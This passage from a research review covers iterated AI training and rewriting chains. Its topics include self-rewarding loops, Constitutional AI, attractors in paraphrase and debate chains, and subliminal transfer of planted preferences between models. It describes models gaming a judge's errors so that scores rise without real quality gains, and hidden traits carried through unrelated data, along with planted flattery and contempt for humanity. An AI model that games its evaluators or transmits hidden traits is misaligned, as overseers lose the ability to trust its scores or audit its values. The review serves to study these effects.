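Choosing real data carefully can reduce how much is needed. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep a share of at least 8 percent. An even mix of real images failed to achieve this when it made up half the data. A mix weighted towards those four classes succeeded when it made up only a third, although it cost slightly more because Wei and colleagues had priced images of those classes higher.

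A language model can also judge its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a procedure in which the reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to an answer. With this reward, the selection formula squares each answer's probability before rescaling. A weaker version multiplies the reward by a factor b, which raises each probability to the power 1 + b instead. This is exactly equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + b).

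With two possible answers, each round multiplies the log-odds by 1 + b. This is the accelerating case of the one-trait equation, where a is greater than 1. At b = 0.1, an answer that starts at 60 percent reaches 94 percent after 20 rounds, while the other falls from 40 percent to 6 percent. This is useful if the model's most probable answer is usually the best one, but otherwise it makes the mistake more common.

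### Written principles as an anchor

Developers can tie a model's judgements to a fixed text. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its answers to fit a list of written principles. It also compares pairs of answers by those principles, and its choices provide the reward for further training. The list stays the same from round to round, but a model has to interpret it, and its existing preferences can affect how it applies vague principles.

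Suppose that a principle favours admitting uncertainty, which adds 0.1 to the reward, and that the model admits uncertainty in 10 percent of its answers. Suppose also that its judgements favour its own usual answers with b = 0.1. Then

next log-odds = 1.1 × log-odds + 0.1

The two forces balance when 27 percent of answers show the behaviour (a log-odds of −1). The behaviour spreads if its share is above that level, but disappears if its share is below it, even though the principle favours the behaviour. The table shows the share of answers that admit uncertainty, starting from 10 percent.

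| What acts on the chain | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle alone | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| Principle and 10% original data | 17% | 22% | 28% |
| Principle and self-preference | 1.6% | 0.01% | practically 0 |

If the first model judges every round, the decline no longer accelerates. The behaviour's share would still fall to about 3 percent after ten rounds, because the first model's preference for its usual answers outweighs the principle.

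The outcome depends heavily on the assumed value of b. At b = 0.02, the principle prevails from any starting share above 0.7 percent. A fixed text is therefore a good anchor only if it affects the judgements strongly compared with the model's bias toward what it already does. Clear principles and worked examples should help, since they leave less to interpretation.

### Stalled gains and gamed judges

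Replacing the judge's training data as the model changes can correct a bias, but perhaps only after several rounds. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tracks a bias that rose along with answer quality over five rounds of RLHF. In each round, the researchers retrained the reward model, a network that predicts which answer people prefer, on new comparisons. The share of biased answers climbed quickly towards 100 percent in the first three rounds, then rose more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth.

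The correction happened because nearly all answers had become biased. Most new comparisons were then between two biased answers, which could not train the reward model to favour the bias. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because bias and answer quality were strongly correlated.

A score can also rise through gaming, in which a model exploits a judge's errors instead of improving. If the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error by the judge, both normally distributed, then under the selection formula each round raises the average of each part by that part's variance. If the error accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, a fifth of the apparent gain is false from the first round. Quality usually has a ceiling, and answers differ less in quality as they approach it, so the judge's errors account for a growing share of any further gain.

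The case for selection as a safeguard relies on tasks with an outside reference. Feng and Yi both got their clearest language results by comparing summaries with human-written ones, and a program can check eigenvalues exactly. In such tasks a judge only has to recognise good answers, which is often much easier than producing them. Many questions of value have no agreed answer, so the judge's preferences become the reference.

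A filter protects only the behavior it tests, even if the test is perfect. If it checks only mathematical answers, a model's refusals can drift through sampling error or any chance correlation with correct mathematics, so self-training could weaken them while the test scores keep rising. Adding real data does not always make up for a bad judge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers manipulated which images went into the next round, and a limited amount of real data failed to protect the model.

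## Repeated rewriting and conversation by unchanged models

In a rewriting chain, the model stays the same but the text can change a lot. Perez and colleagues started one chain with an angry online comment in which a Vietnam veteran tells another man he is an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". They told GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to continue the text, then to continue each new continuation. The fiftieth text was a loving farewell to a dead friend.

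The chain ended in an appeal for empathy and authentic relationships when the instruction was to take inspiration from each text, and in a short, cool letter when it was to rephrase without changing the meaning. The letter's writer still complains of the man's arrogance but says their friendship is over, whereas the original commenter denies they were ever friends.

### Where rewritten texts end up

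The experiment ran 1,800 chains on six models from three companies, with 100 chains for each combination of model and instruction. The starting texts were five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. Perez and colleagues scored every text on four properties: toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and depends largely on a list of rated words. Difficulty is based on long sentences and long words.

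Suppose the regression line for positivity, final = I + s × initial, has I = 0.3 and s = 0.4. The attractor, I/(1 − s), is then 0.5, and its strength, 1 − s, is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 should reach 0.1 after 50 steps, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 should reach 0.66. If the next 50 steps follow the same line, the two texts should reach 0.34 and about 0.56. The gap between them shrinks from 1.4 to 0.56 after the first 50 steps and to about 0.22 after the next 50.

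Every combination of model, instruction and property had a slope between −1 and 1, so all of them had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were stronger when the instruction gave the model more freedom. They were 0.22 to 0.42 stronger (95 percent credible interval) for continuing a text than for rephrasing it, and taking inspiration from it fell in between. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, 0.13 to 0.36 stronger than those for positivity, and the toxicity of the texts quickly dropped to almost zero.

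Continuing a text and rephrasing it differ in more than how much freedom the model has, so Perez and colleagues also varied freedom alone, by asking Llama 3 8B for changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". The pull grew as the permitted changes got larger, for every property except length.

But a small slope shows only that a chain's final score depends little on its initial one. When a model continues a text, it outputs only the continuation, so the original text is gone after one step. The initial score is then unlikely to predict the final one, wherever the chains end up. If the final texts were scattered at random over the whole scale, the slope would be zero and the attractor would have the maximum strength of 1. Chains have converged only if their final scores also lie close together. They do for toxicity, but the positivity scores of the two Llama 3 models ended in two separate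 clusters. A straight-line fit may well put the attractor between such clusters, where few texts end.

Measurement error can look like a pull here too, because two equally warm paraphrases may contain different words from the positivity list. Suppose such errors account for a fifth of the variance in the initial scores, and the chain doesn't change the texts' warmth. The fitted slope is then 0.8 instead of 1, which gives a strength of 0.2 and an attractor at the average of the starting texts. This bias matters most for rephrasing, where the estimated pull is weakest.

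The method also assumes that all steps work alike, but the first is the only one in which the model receives text written by a person. If that step alone reduced the slope to 0.4 and the other 49 changed nothing, the fit would be the same as for a slow, steady pull, but the texts would get no closer to the attractor after the first step. In most conditions, the distribution of scores after later steps did grow further from the distribution after the first, so the change usually continued. Perez and colleagues also estimated attractors from the first ten generations and compared them by eye with the texts' scores after 50, which had moved in the predicted direction.

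However, a steady pull and a single jump would give different slopes after ten steps. If the slope is 0.4 after 50 steps, a steady pull implies a slope of 0.83 after ten, while a jump in the first step implies 0.4. Comparing the two fitted slopes would have been a sharper test than looking at the direction.

The toxicity finding is based on few texts. Abstracts and news articles are rarely rude, so presumably only about four of the 20 starting texts, all social media comments, were noticeably toxic. Repeating the experiment with 100 starting texts and Llama 3 8B gave similar results, which reduces this concern.

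A bigger limitation is that the four scores measure very little of a text's meaning. The farewell to the dead friend and the appeal for authentic relationships are both warm and polite, so a regression on positivity or toxicity would give nearly the same end state for both. A text can also change completely while its scores stay level.

Some chains also moved in jumps that a regression cannot represent. In one, Mistral 7B was continuing a text about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players when it went from 12 hashtags in one generation to 283 in the next. By generation 45, the text consisted of hashtags with short slogans. In this group of chains, the length sometimes fell back to its earlier value just as suddenly, which suggests that the chains had more than one resting state. Perez and colleagues removed these hashtags before their main analysis.

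### Two-step cycles

Rephrasing gave the weakest attractors for the four properties, but it produces the two-step cycles in wording that Wang and colleagues found. Their 15-round test covered eight models in English and four in Chinese. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. Edit distance is roughly the share of characters that have to change to turn one version into the other. In English, the score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

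A high score alone does not prove that there is a cycle, since a text that never changed would score 1. Neighbouring versions must also be far apart. One test met both conditions. When the prompt demanded varied grammar and syntax, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, about half the 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a natural paraphrase of A, then A is usually a natural paraphrase of B. The instruction rules out returning the same text, so the model's most likely reply to B is something close to A. Their measurements fit this explanation. At first, the model gave low probability to the previous version when it received the current one, but within a few rounds the previous version became about as predictable as the next one. With an ordinary prompt, perplexity fell to about 1.2,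 which means the model was almost certain of every next token.

Changing the rule provides better evidence. When the model was given the last two versions and had to write something different from both, the two-step cycle became a three-step one. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it into another language and back, also produced two-step cycles, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87.

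The cycles are hard to break. They persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when four models from three developers took turns. Replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, though swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more, but the text turned into nonsense before the cycle disappeared.

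The way the researchers selected candidates probably makes the cycles look stronger than they are in ordinary use. The model produced ten candidates in each round, and the researchers passed the most probable one to the next round, which favours familiar wording. Picking a candidate at random instead noticeably reduced the periodicity.

### Programs that stop changing shape

It is hard to define exactly when two paragraphs are the same, but easy to do so for two short computer programs. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (*Mutation Without Variation*, 2026) gave a language model a small program that steers an agent around a grid and asked it for a modified version. They accepted every valid answer and repeated this 300 times. They counted both whole programs and "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

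They also ran chains without a language model, in which a conventional algorithm replaced a random part of the program with new random code. This baseline shows how much variety the programming language allows, and none of the text experiments has a similar one. The table gives the average number of different programs and skeletons per chain. Each of the first four rows averages 30 chains run with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model.

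| What the instruction asked for | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement, no language model | about 270 | about 143 |

Across 50 versions of the instruction and three starting programs, 87 percent of the chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons. Many kept returning to the same few programs. One chain alternated between two programs for most of its 300 steps, like the paraphrases of Wang and colleagues.

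Gurkan and colleagues conclude that language models have a built-in bias toward uniform structure. But their table shows that the same model matched the random baseline when instructed to make exploratory modifications, which weakens this claim. The baseline is also an unfair comparison for the other instructions. Asking for a small mutation more or less tells the model to keep the structure, while the baseline algorithm can replace a large part of the program in one step. A baseline limited to small edits would show how much of the repetition comes from the model.

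The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six distinct programs, all with the same skeleton, whereas GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced as many as 301, with no repeats. These figures come from one chain per model and instruction, but the models ranked in much the same order under all four instructions.

### Why style settles while facts disappear

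Of the five reversible tasks that Wang and colleagues tested, translation there and back had the highest periodicity score, 0.87. Even so, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran translation chains for 100 rounds and found that the facts kept eroding.

In one chain, Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated a news item into Thai and back into English. In the original, a lorry driver is fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus is fined $50,000 after a large rock came loose from it. By the fiftieth, the bus has become the victim and receives $50,000 in compensation because a rock struck it. By the hundredth, the compensation goes to a small car. The text still reads like a short news item and still contains the number 50,000.

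The model's weights contain a great deal of information about how news items sound, so it can restore that style at every step, even after a clumsy translation. But the fact of who dropped the slabs exists only in the text, and if one step garbles it, no later step can recover it. Mohamed and colleagues used news from 2024 to reduce the chance that the models already knew the stories. In terms of the one-trait equation, style has a reference value m to return to, while facts can only be lost.

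A periodicity score can't detect such losses if they are slow. Suppose each round garbles 2 percent of the facts that are still intact. Versions two rounds apart differ in about 4 percent of those facts, so the score stays high throughout. But 74 percent of the original facts remain after 15 rounds, and only 13 percent remain after 100.

To measure the losses, the researchers split each new English version into separate claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judge whether the original text supported them. A chain that only left facts out could still score high, so the decline they found comes from unsupported claims, as in the story of the bus.

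Facts survived much better with some intermediate languages than with others. On news articles, Llama's score fell by an average of 0.004 per round with French and 0.018 with Thai. Mistral 7B's score fell by 0.007 with French and 0.038 with Thai. These cannot be plain averages over all 100 rounds, because a loss of 0.038 per round would reduce the score to zero within 27 rounds, but they still allow the languages to be compared. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models saw less Thai in training and make more mistakes in it.

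When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, and two models shared the work, the score fell to 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. With only French and Thai, it was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. The researchers attribute the faster loss to the greater complexity of the chain, but a round with four intermediate languages also contains five translations instead of three, which accounts for part of the difference.

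The levelling off at 0.04 does not by itself show that the text has reached an attractor. The score measures agreement with the original, so once almost nothing of the original is left, it can hardly fall further, however much the text keeps changing. Testing whether the text itself has settled requires comparing late versions with each other, as Wang's study does.

Random sampling seems to cause much of the loss. With French and a temperature very close to zero, where the model almost always picks the most likely token, the score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. Presumably the text had reached a fixed point or a short cycle before it lost much. At a temperature of 1, the score kept falling. Each random error is small and may go in any direction, but later rounds can't undo it, so the losses add up.

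Rephrasing in English had similar effects. In a test with 30 news articles, factual accuracy declined more steadily than in translation and hadn't clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Llama alone lost the least accuracy, and a chain using three models lost the most.

### Instructions to be accurate

Mohamed and colleagues found that a prompt that forbade adding, omitting or modifying details preserved more of the facts than a bare request for a translation. Other experiments include such instructions without considering how they affect the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, repeats one such experiment. In the original, 15 model agents passed a message along a chain, each instructed to convey it "as accurately as possible".

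For the review, researchers reran this chain with the original instruction, without it, and with the opposite instruction, which told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. They measured how similar in meaning each message was to the original. The similarity fell significantly faster without the instruction than with it. They conclude that the original chain was accurate because of the prompt.

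They also report no statistically significant difference between the chain without an instruction and the chain with the reversed one. This is weak evidence for the remarkable conclusion that a model given no instruction distorts a message as much as one instructed to do so, because the sample was small and the p-value of 0.079 was close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

Instructing agents to be accurate slows the loss but does not anchor the chain to the original message. Each agent compares its message only with the one it received, which already contains all earlier mistakes, so even a perfectly accurate agent passes them on. If every agent also received the original message, later agents could correct earlier errors. The original message would then be an anchor, like the original data kept in a training chain.

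The results of a chain always reflect the instruction as well as the model's own tendencies. This is the most consistent finding across the rewriting experiments. Changing the wording of the task moved GPT-3.5's final text from a complaint to a eulogy and raised the number of skeletons Gemini visited from fewer than two to 140.

### Models in conversation

Two models that talk to each other also form a chain, since each reply becomes part of the other model's prompt. Unlike in a rewriting chain, the earlier messages, including the starting point, stay in the prompt. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. One model argued for a statement and the other against it, and each received reasons for its side.

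The researchers converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic so that debates on different topics could be compared. They first had each model debate a copy of itself. The replies of different models started close together and moved apart over the debate, until each model's replies ended in their own region. The same thing happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". Selected debates that the researchers ran three times ended in similar regions each time.

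To show that the regions are separate, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. They take a value above 1 as a sign of separation, and all the models exceed it. But this score can never fall below 1. For models A and B with spreads W(A) and W(B), and a distance D between the centres of their regions, it equals

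1 + (W(B) + D²)/W(A)

Two regions with equal spreads and the same centre would score 2. The scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron, an Nvidia model, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and four of the eight are below 2. Gemini Flash's high score suggests a distinct region, but the scores for several other models are no evidence of one. The diverging paths and the repeated debates support the claim better.

When two different models debated, each tended to move from its own end region toward its partner's. Ko and Geiping measure how far each model moves along the line between the two regions. If one model went 10 percent of the way and its partner 40 percent, the gap would close by half. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted its partners strongly but shifted little itself. Its partners took on some of its habits, such as commenting on the debate itself. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was especially easy to move.

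Mixed conversations are hard to predict by averaging the two models' behavior, because the models influence the conversation unequally. Perez and colleagues saw something similar in rewriting chains where Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B took turns. The estimated attractor was often, but not always, between the attractors of the two models on their own.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic reported the best-known end state of this kind, which it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model. According to Ko and Geiping's account of the card, two copies of the model talked freely, and in more than 90 percent of conversations they moved from philosophical questions to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic exchanges with a tiny vocabulary.

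Researchers still don't understand well why these conversations drift toward gratitude. Ko and Geiping cite one proposed explanation, that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the message it received. If each reply were 10 percent warmer than the last, the warmth would grow about seventeenfold in 30 messages. In the one-trait equation, this means a would be greater than 1. But an ordinary attractor could lead to the same result. Conversations that open in a hostile tone could help distinguish the two explanations, because amplification should make them more hostile, while an attractor with a wide basin should still draw them toward gratitude.

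Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the pattern in models from other companies. They had six models from six developers, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3, each hold 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. Several reached the bliss state, so it can't result from something unique to Anthropic's training. However, the models may share a lot of training data, and some may have learned from text about the Claude conversations, which many people discussed online after 2025.

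They also tested whether such a conversation changes what a model does next. After a dialogue ended, they gave the model questions from two psychological surveys about the nature of the world and requests from safety benchmarks, including one with 300 prompts on hazardous subjects such as chemistry and biology. The dialogues shifted the survey answers in consistent directions and increased the share of safe responses. Responses were safest overall after bliss conversations.

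The experiment can't easily show that bliss makes models safer, because the researchers didn't control which conversations reached the bliss state. If models that are already safer reach it more often, their answers would look safer even if the state had no effect. Dialogue in general also increased safe responses, so the spiritual content can explain at most part of the gain.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested a 171-word system prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. It too improved safety and made the models describe the world as safer and more alive. A long conversation may work similarly, as a long prompt that the model has written for itself.

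### End states and trained values

None of these experiments changed the models' weights, so a model starts each new conversation with the same tendencies as before. A bliss conversation or a chain of paraphrases can have a lasting effect on models only if its text enters a later model's training data.

An end state might still reveal something about the values that training has already produced, much as iterated learning can reveal a learner's prior. Some support comes from Perez and colleagues, who compared two base models with their "instruct" versions, which developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The instruct versions pulled texts toward low toxicity more strongly, and their attractors were shorter, more difficult texts.

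But the position of the toxicity attractor hardly differed between the base and instruct versions. An observer who tested only the instruct version might credit fine-tuning for its polite final texts, even though the base model's chains were converging on almost the same toxicity level. The comparison covers only Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, but it shows why an observer cannot infer from an end state alone which stage of training produced it, or whether the developers intended it.

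Models can also rank differently after many rewrites than after one. When told to take inspiration from one particular starting text, Mistral 7B produced a less toxic first rewrite than Llama 3 8B, but after nine generations Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. Perez and colleagues therefore argue that developers should evaluate models over many steps. This is sensible for systems that will run for many steps. But a later text is not a truer expression of a model's values than the first, because most users will only receive the first.

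The cycles that Wang and colleagues found result largely from a reversible task and an instruction to change the wording, and they persist when different models take turns. They are a clear example of an end state that has little to do with values.

Spiritual bliss can give a misleading picture of how models describe the world when asked directly. In surveys that Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave before any dialogue, the models as a group described the world as less good, less safe and less alive than people do. The models that drifted into gratitude and wonder when they talked to themselves came from this group. A comparison of the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 70B suggests that fine-tuning is responsible for the bleaker answers, since the base model's answers on these three scales were within the human range.

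## Planted preferences passed down a line of models

In a training chain, unlike a rewriting chain, text from earlier models can change the preferences of later ones. To measure this effect, researchers plant a preference in the first model, pass on only its outputs, and check whether later models still show it.

### Preferences carried by unrelated data

A language model can pass on a preference for owls through text that never mentions owls. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this finding in a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, had it produce material with no apparent connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to it. A "student" model fine-tuned on the rest often acquired the trait anyway. They called this subliminal learning.

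A replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found that the effect is real but uneven. In the strongest case, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after learning from teachers told to love them, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

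Teacher and student usually have to share a base model for a preference to pass between them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a language model processes text, it computes activations, which are lists of values that each layer passes to the next. An instruction to love cats shifts these activations in a roughly constant direction. Adding the same shift artificially, called steering, makes an uninstructed model favour cats. The shift also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways peculiar to that model. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour cats. In a different model, that direction has other effects.

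When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Cancelling the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference, so a single direction explains much of the effect but not all. The teacher and student may not always need to share a base. Vo and colleagues cite work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between different kinds of model.

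The student's preference can differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 colours, cities or animals to prefer and measured how much the student's probability of naming each of the 30 rose. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of naming "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3 percent of their evaluations, at least one other option gained more than the one the teacher preferred.

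With 29 other options, one of them would come first about 97 percent of the time if the gains were random, so that figure alone doesn't show that the preference failed to transmit. Related options gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 experimental conditions, which is better evidence that preferences shifted. A planted preference could therefore shift towards related options along a chain of models, and a test that counts only the original preference would record this as decay. Zhao and Zhong studied single steps, so it isn't known how far the preference would shift over several.

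### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues extended subliminal learning from one step to ten, using lineages of models with a planted preference for owls. The first model in each lineage learned the preference from 90 question-and-answer pairs. Each later model started as a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. The researchers then asked each model 20 new questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. The base model, without any of this training, never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

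They ran this test both with Qwen's default system prompt, which all the training had used, and with the system prompt left empty. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's words, and Qwen's default tells the model its name and that it is a helpful assistant. The table averages the three lineages, and its last row gives an internal measure as a share of the first model's value.

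| | First model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl answers, default system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Owl answers, empty system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Internal measure, default system prompt | 100% | 74.6% | 57.5% |

The first step differs from the rest because the training data change from text about owls to numbers. If the later declines continued at their average rate of about 10 percent per generation, about 7 percent of answers would still mention owls in generation 20.

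The loss slowed from an average of 14 percent per generation up to the fifth to 7 percent after that. A curve that levels off fits the ten points slightly better than one that falls to zero, but it levels off at 23 percent, and the last generation is already below that. Vo and colleagues conclude that ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference keeps decaying slowly or eventually levels off.

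It would be odd for the preference to level off above zero. Nothing outside the chain adds to the owl preference, so the one-trait equation settles only at the base model's rate, which is zero. For the preference to survive indefinitely, students would have to copy a weak preference more faithfully than a strong one. The internal measure provides slight evidence of this, since it kept 95.5 percent of its value per step in the early generations and 98.5 percent in the later ones. If the decline kept slowing along the curve that Vo and colleagues fitted, the measure would still be at 45 percent of the first model's value in generation 100, but this extrapolates to ten times as many generations as they tested.

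### What the internal measure can establish

To build the measure, the researchers gave the base model and a first model trained to prefer owls the same 20 questions about choosing animals, and recorded the activations just before each answer began. The average difference between the two models' activations gives the direction in which learning the owl preference moved them. The researchers then measured how far each later model's activations had moved from the base model's in that direction. To keep the test fair, they scored each lineage against the direction from the other two lineages' first models.

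With the empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers. The same counting method found many owl mentions in the first models' answers under the same conditions, so the method doesn't explain the zero count. Yet the measure was still positive on all 20 questions in all three lineages, and it averaged about 27 percent of the first models' values at the layer Vo and colleagues mainly report.

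With the empty prompt, even the first generation mentioned owls in only 2 of 180 answers, so the preference depended on the training prompt from the first step. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the same dependence in single-step experiments. One of their student models mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers with the default prompt and 13 percent with an empty one, close to the untrained model's 9 percent. For cats and eagles, most of the effect disappeared when they switched off the student's learned changes at a single word in the prompt, "Qwen".

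A model can give a positive reading without preferring owls. A decoy direction, built from two sets of prompts about dolphins, also gave positive readings. Students in a fourth lineage never acquired the preference, but their readings were still positive, at 15 to 18 percent of their first model's value with the default prompt. The measure can evidently pick up other changes from the first models' training.

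Vo and colleagues therefore tried steering. They took the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation model and the base model, and added it to the base model's activations while it wrote. At the highest steering strength they report in full, the base model mentioned owls in 21.1 percent of answers with the default prompt and 18.9 percent with the empty one. Differences taken from the fourth lineage and from a lineage with no planted preference produced no mentions of owls. The steering results are much better evidence than the readings alone that ten rounds of numbers had passed on something specific to owls.

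The steering experiment is weaker evidence about what the silent models were doing, because the researchers calculated the steering direction with the default prompt in place and added it at nearly the size of the activations themselves. It shows that adding the learned change to the activations can produce owls without the default prompt, but not that a hidden preference was active in the tenth-generation model while the prompt was empty. The owls came back as soon as the default prompt was restored, which shows that the preference was still stored in the weights.

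A test of a model's values can miss a trait completely if it leaves out the system prompt used in training. The internal measure would be hard to use as a general remedy because building it requires the first models of other lineages with the same trait, which an auditor who doesn't already suspect a specific trait wouldn't have. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a model that no longer shows the preference in any context could still pass it on.

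### How typical the three lineages are

The decay rates come from three chains that worked. Vo and colleagues trained eight first models that differed only in their random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, because some models kept writing words. The researchers considered this share when picking two of the three seeds used for the chains.

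The fourth lineage started from the model with the lowest share and lost the preference at the first step. Lack of data is probably the main reason. When the researchers cut a successful model's data to the same small size, the next model mentioned owls in 3.9 percent of answers instead of 36.7 percent. These figures come from an earlier set of questions and can't be compared with the table. An average over randomly chosen seeds would include some lineages like this one and show faster decay.

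The measurements are also coarse. Each lineage's final rate is based on 60 answers to 20 questions, and the uncertainty for any one lineage runs from roughly 7 to 35 percent. The preference was also strong and harmless, and it was planted in only one model of modest size. A weak preference, or one that the base model's safety training opposes, might behave differently.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

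Most experiments on subliminal learning in openly available models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction to them, which for a table of weights W is

new W = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here B is a tall table with r columns, A is a wide table with r rows, and α scales the correction. The number r is the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000 and can change the activations in only eight independent directions.

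Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for owls, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. They conclude that the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA and an unstable way for traits to spread.

Blank and colleagues agree on most of the facts. Full fine-tuning didn't transmit a preference in any of the three models they tested. But they think low rank strengthens a process that can also occur without it. When they steered a teacher directly, students sometimes learned the steering direction even under full fine-tuning, though more weakly and less consistently. On this view, no preference appears after full fine-tuning because the learned shift is too small to notice.

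Two other results make it hard to accept "artefact" as the full explanation. Blank's team notes that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in small networks of a simpler type, where it did not depend on the conditions that language models seem to need. Cloud's strongest language-model results also came from OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose. Those results fit Nief's account if the service used LoRA and contradict it otherwise.

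Vo and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 for their lineages, so these can't settle the matter. They also tried rank 64, which Nief and colleagues had found best for owls, and the preference almost vanished in the first student. However, the teacher in that trial produced much less usable data. When students were trained on equal amounts of the original teacher's numbers, a rank-64 student mentioned owls in 12.8 percent of answers and a rank-16 student in 15 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

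Even if the effect depends on LoRA, it matters wherever developers use LoRA to fine-tune models repeatedly, and many do because it costs less. It would matter much less for pre-training, which adjusts all the weights. The dispute concerns only traits hidden in unrelated data. If a trait is visible in the training text, a model can learn it in the ordinary way.

### Seven visible traits

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted and tracked seven visible traits, including flattery, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call bliss. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. In the main design, each model answered open-ended requests for advice, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers. Another language model scored the trait's strength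 from 1 to 100.

The traits mostly faded or stayed level. The amount of data mattered a lot, as iterated learning theory would suggest. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 generations. With a few dozen answers, the results were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew in two runs whose first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation.

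Growth was also rare when the models wrote and learned from free-form documents, a rough imitation of pre-training on web text, occurring in 12 of 270 trials (4.4 percent). Roe and colleagues counted a trial as growth if the score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's in any generation from the fourth onwards. A lucky peak can meet this definition, while a trait that gained one point per generation would need 15 generations to do so. A trait that started at 90 could never qualify.

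Most of the growth they found in the advice experiments looks like chance. They repeated four cases ten times each with new random seeds. When they kept the same first model, flattery grew again in five of ten runs and superstitious optimism in none. When they retrained the first model too, none of the four cases recurred. Growth in the document experiments was somewhat easier to reproduce.

Where traits grew, the writing usually got worse. The most superstitious model reached nearly the maximum score with answers made up mostly of lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural safeguard, since such a model would be useless and easy to spot. But a judge that gives a row of emojis top marks for superstition is measuring something other than a belief about luck, so some of the apparent growth in traits may be collapse in the writing.

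### Growth without a restart

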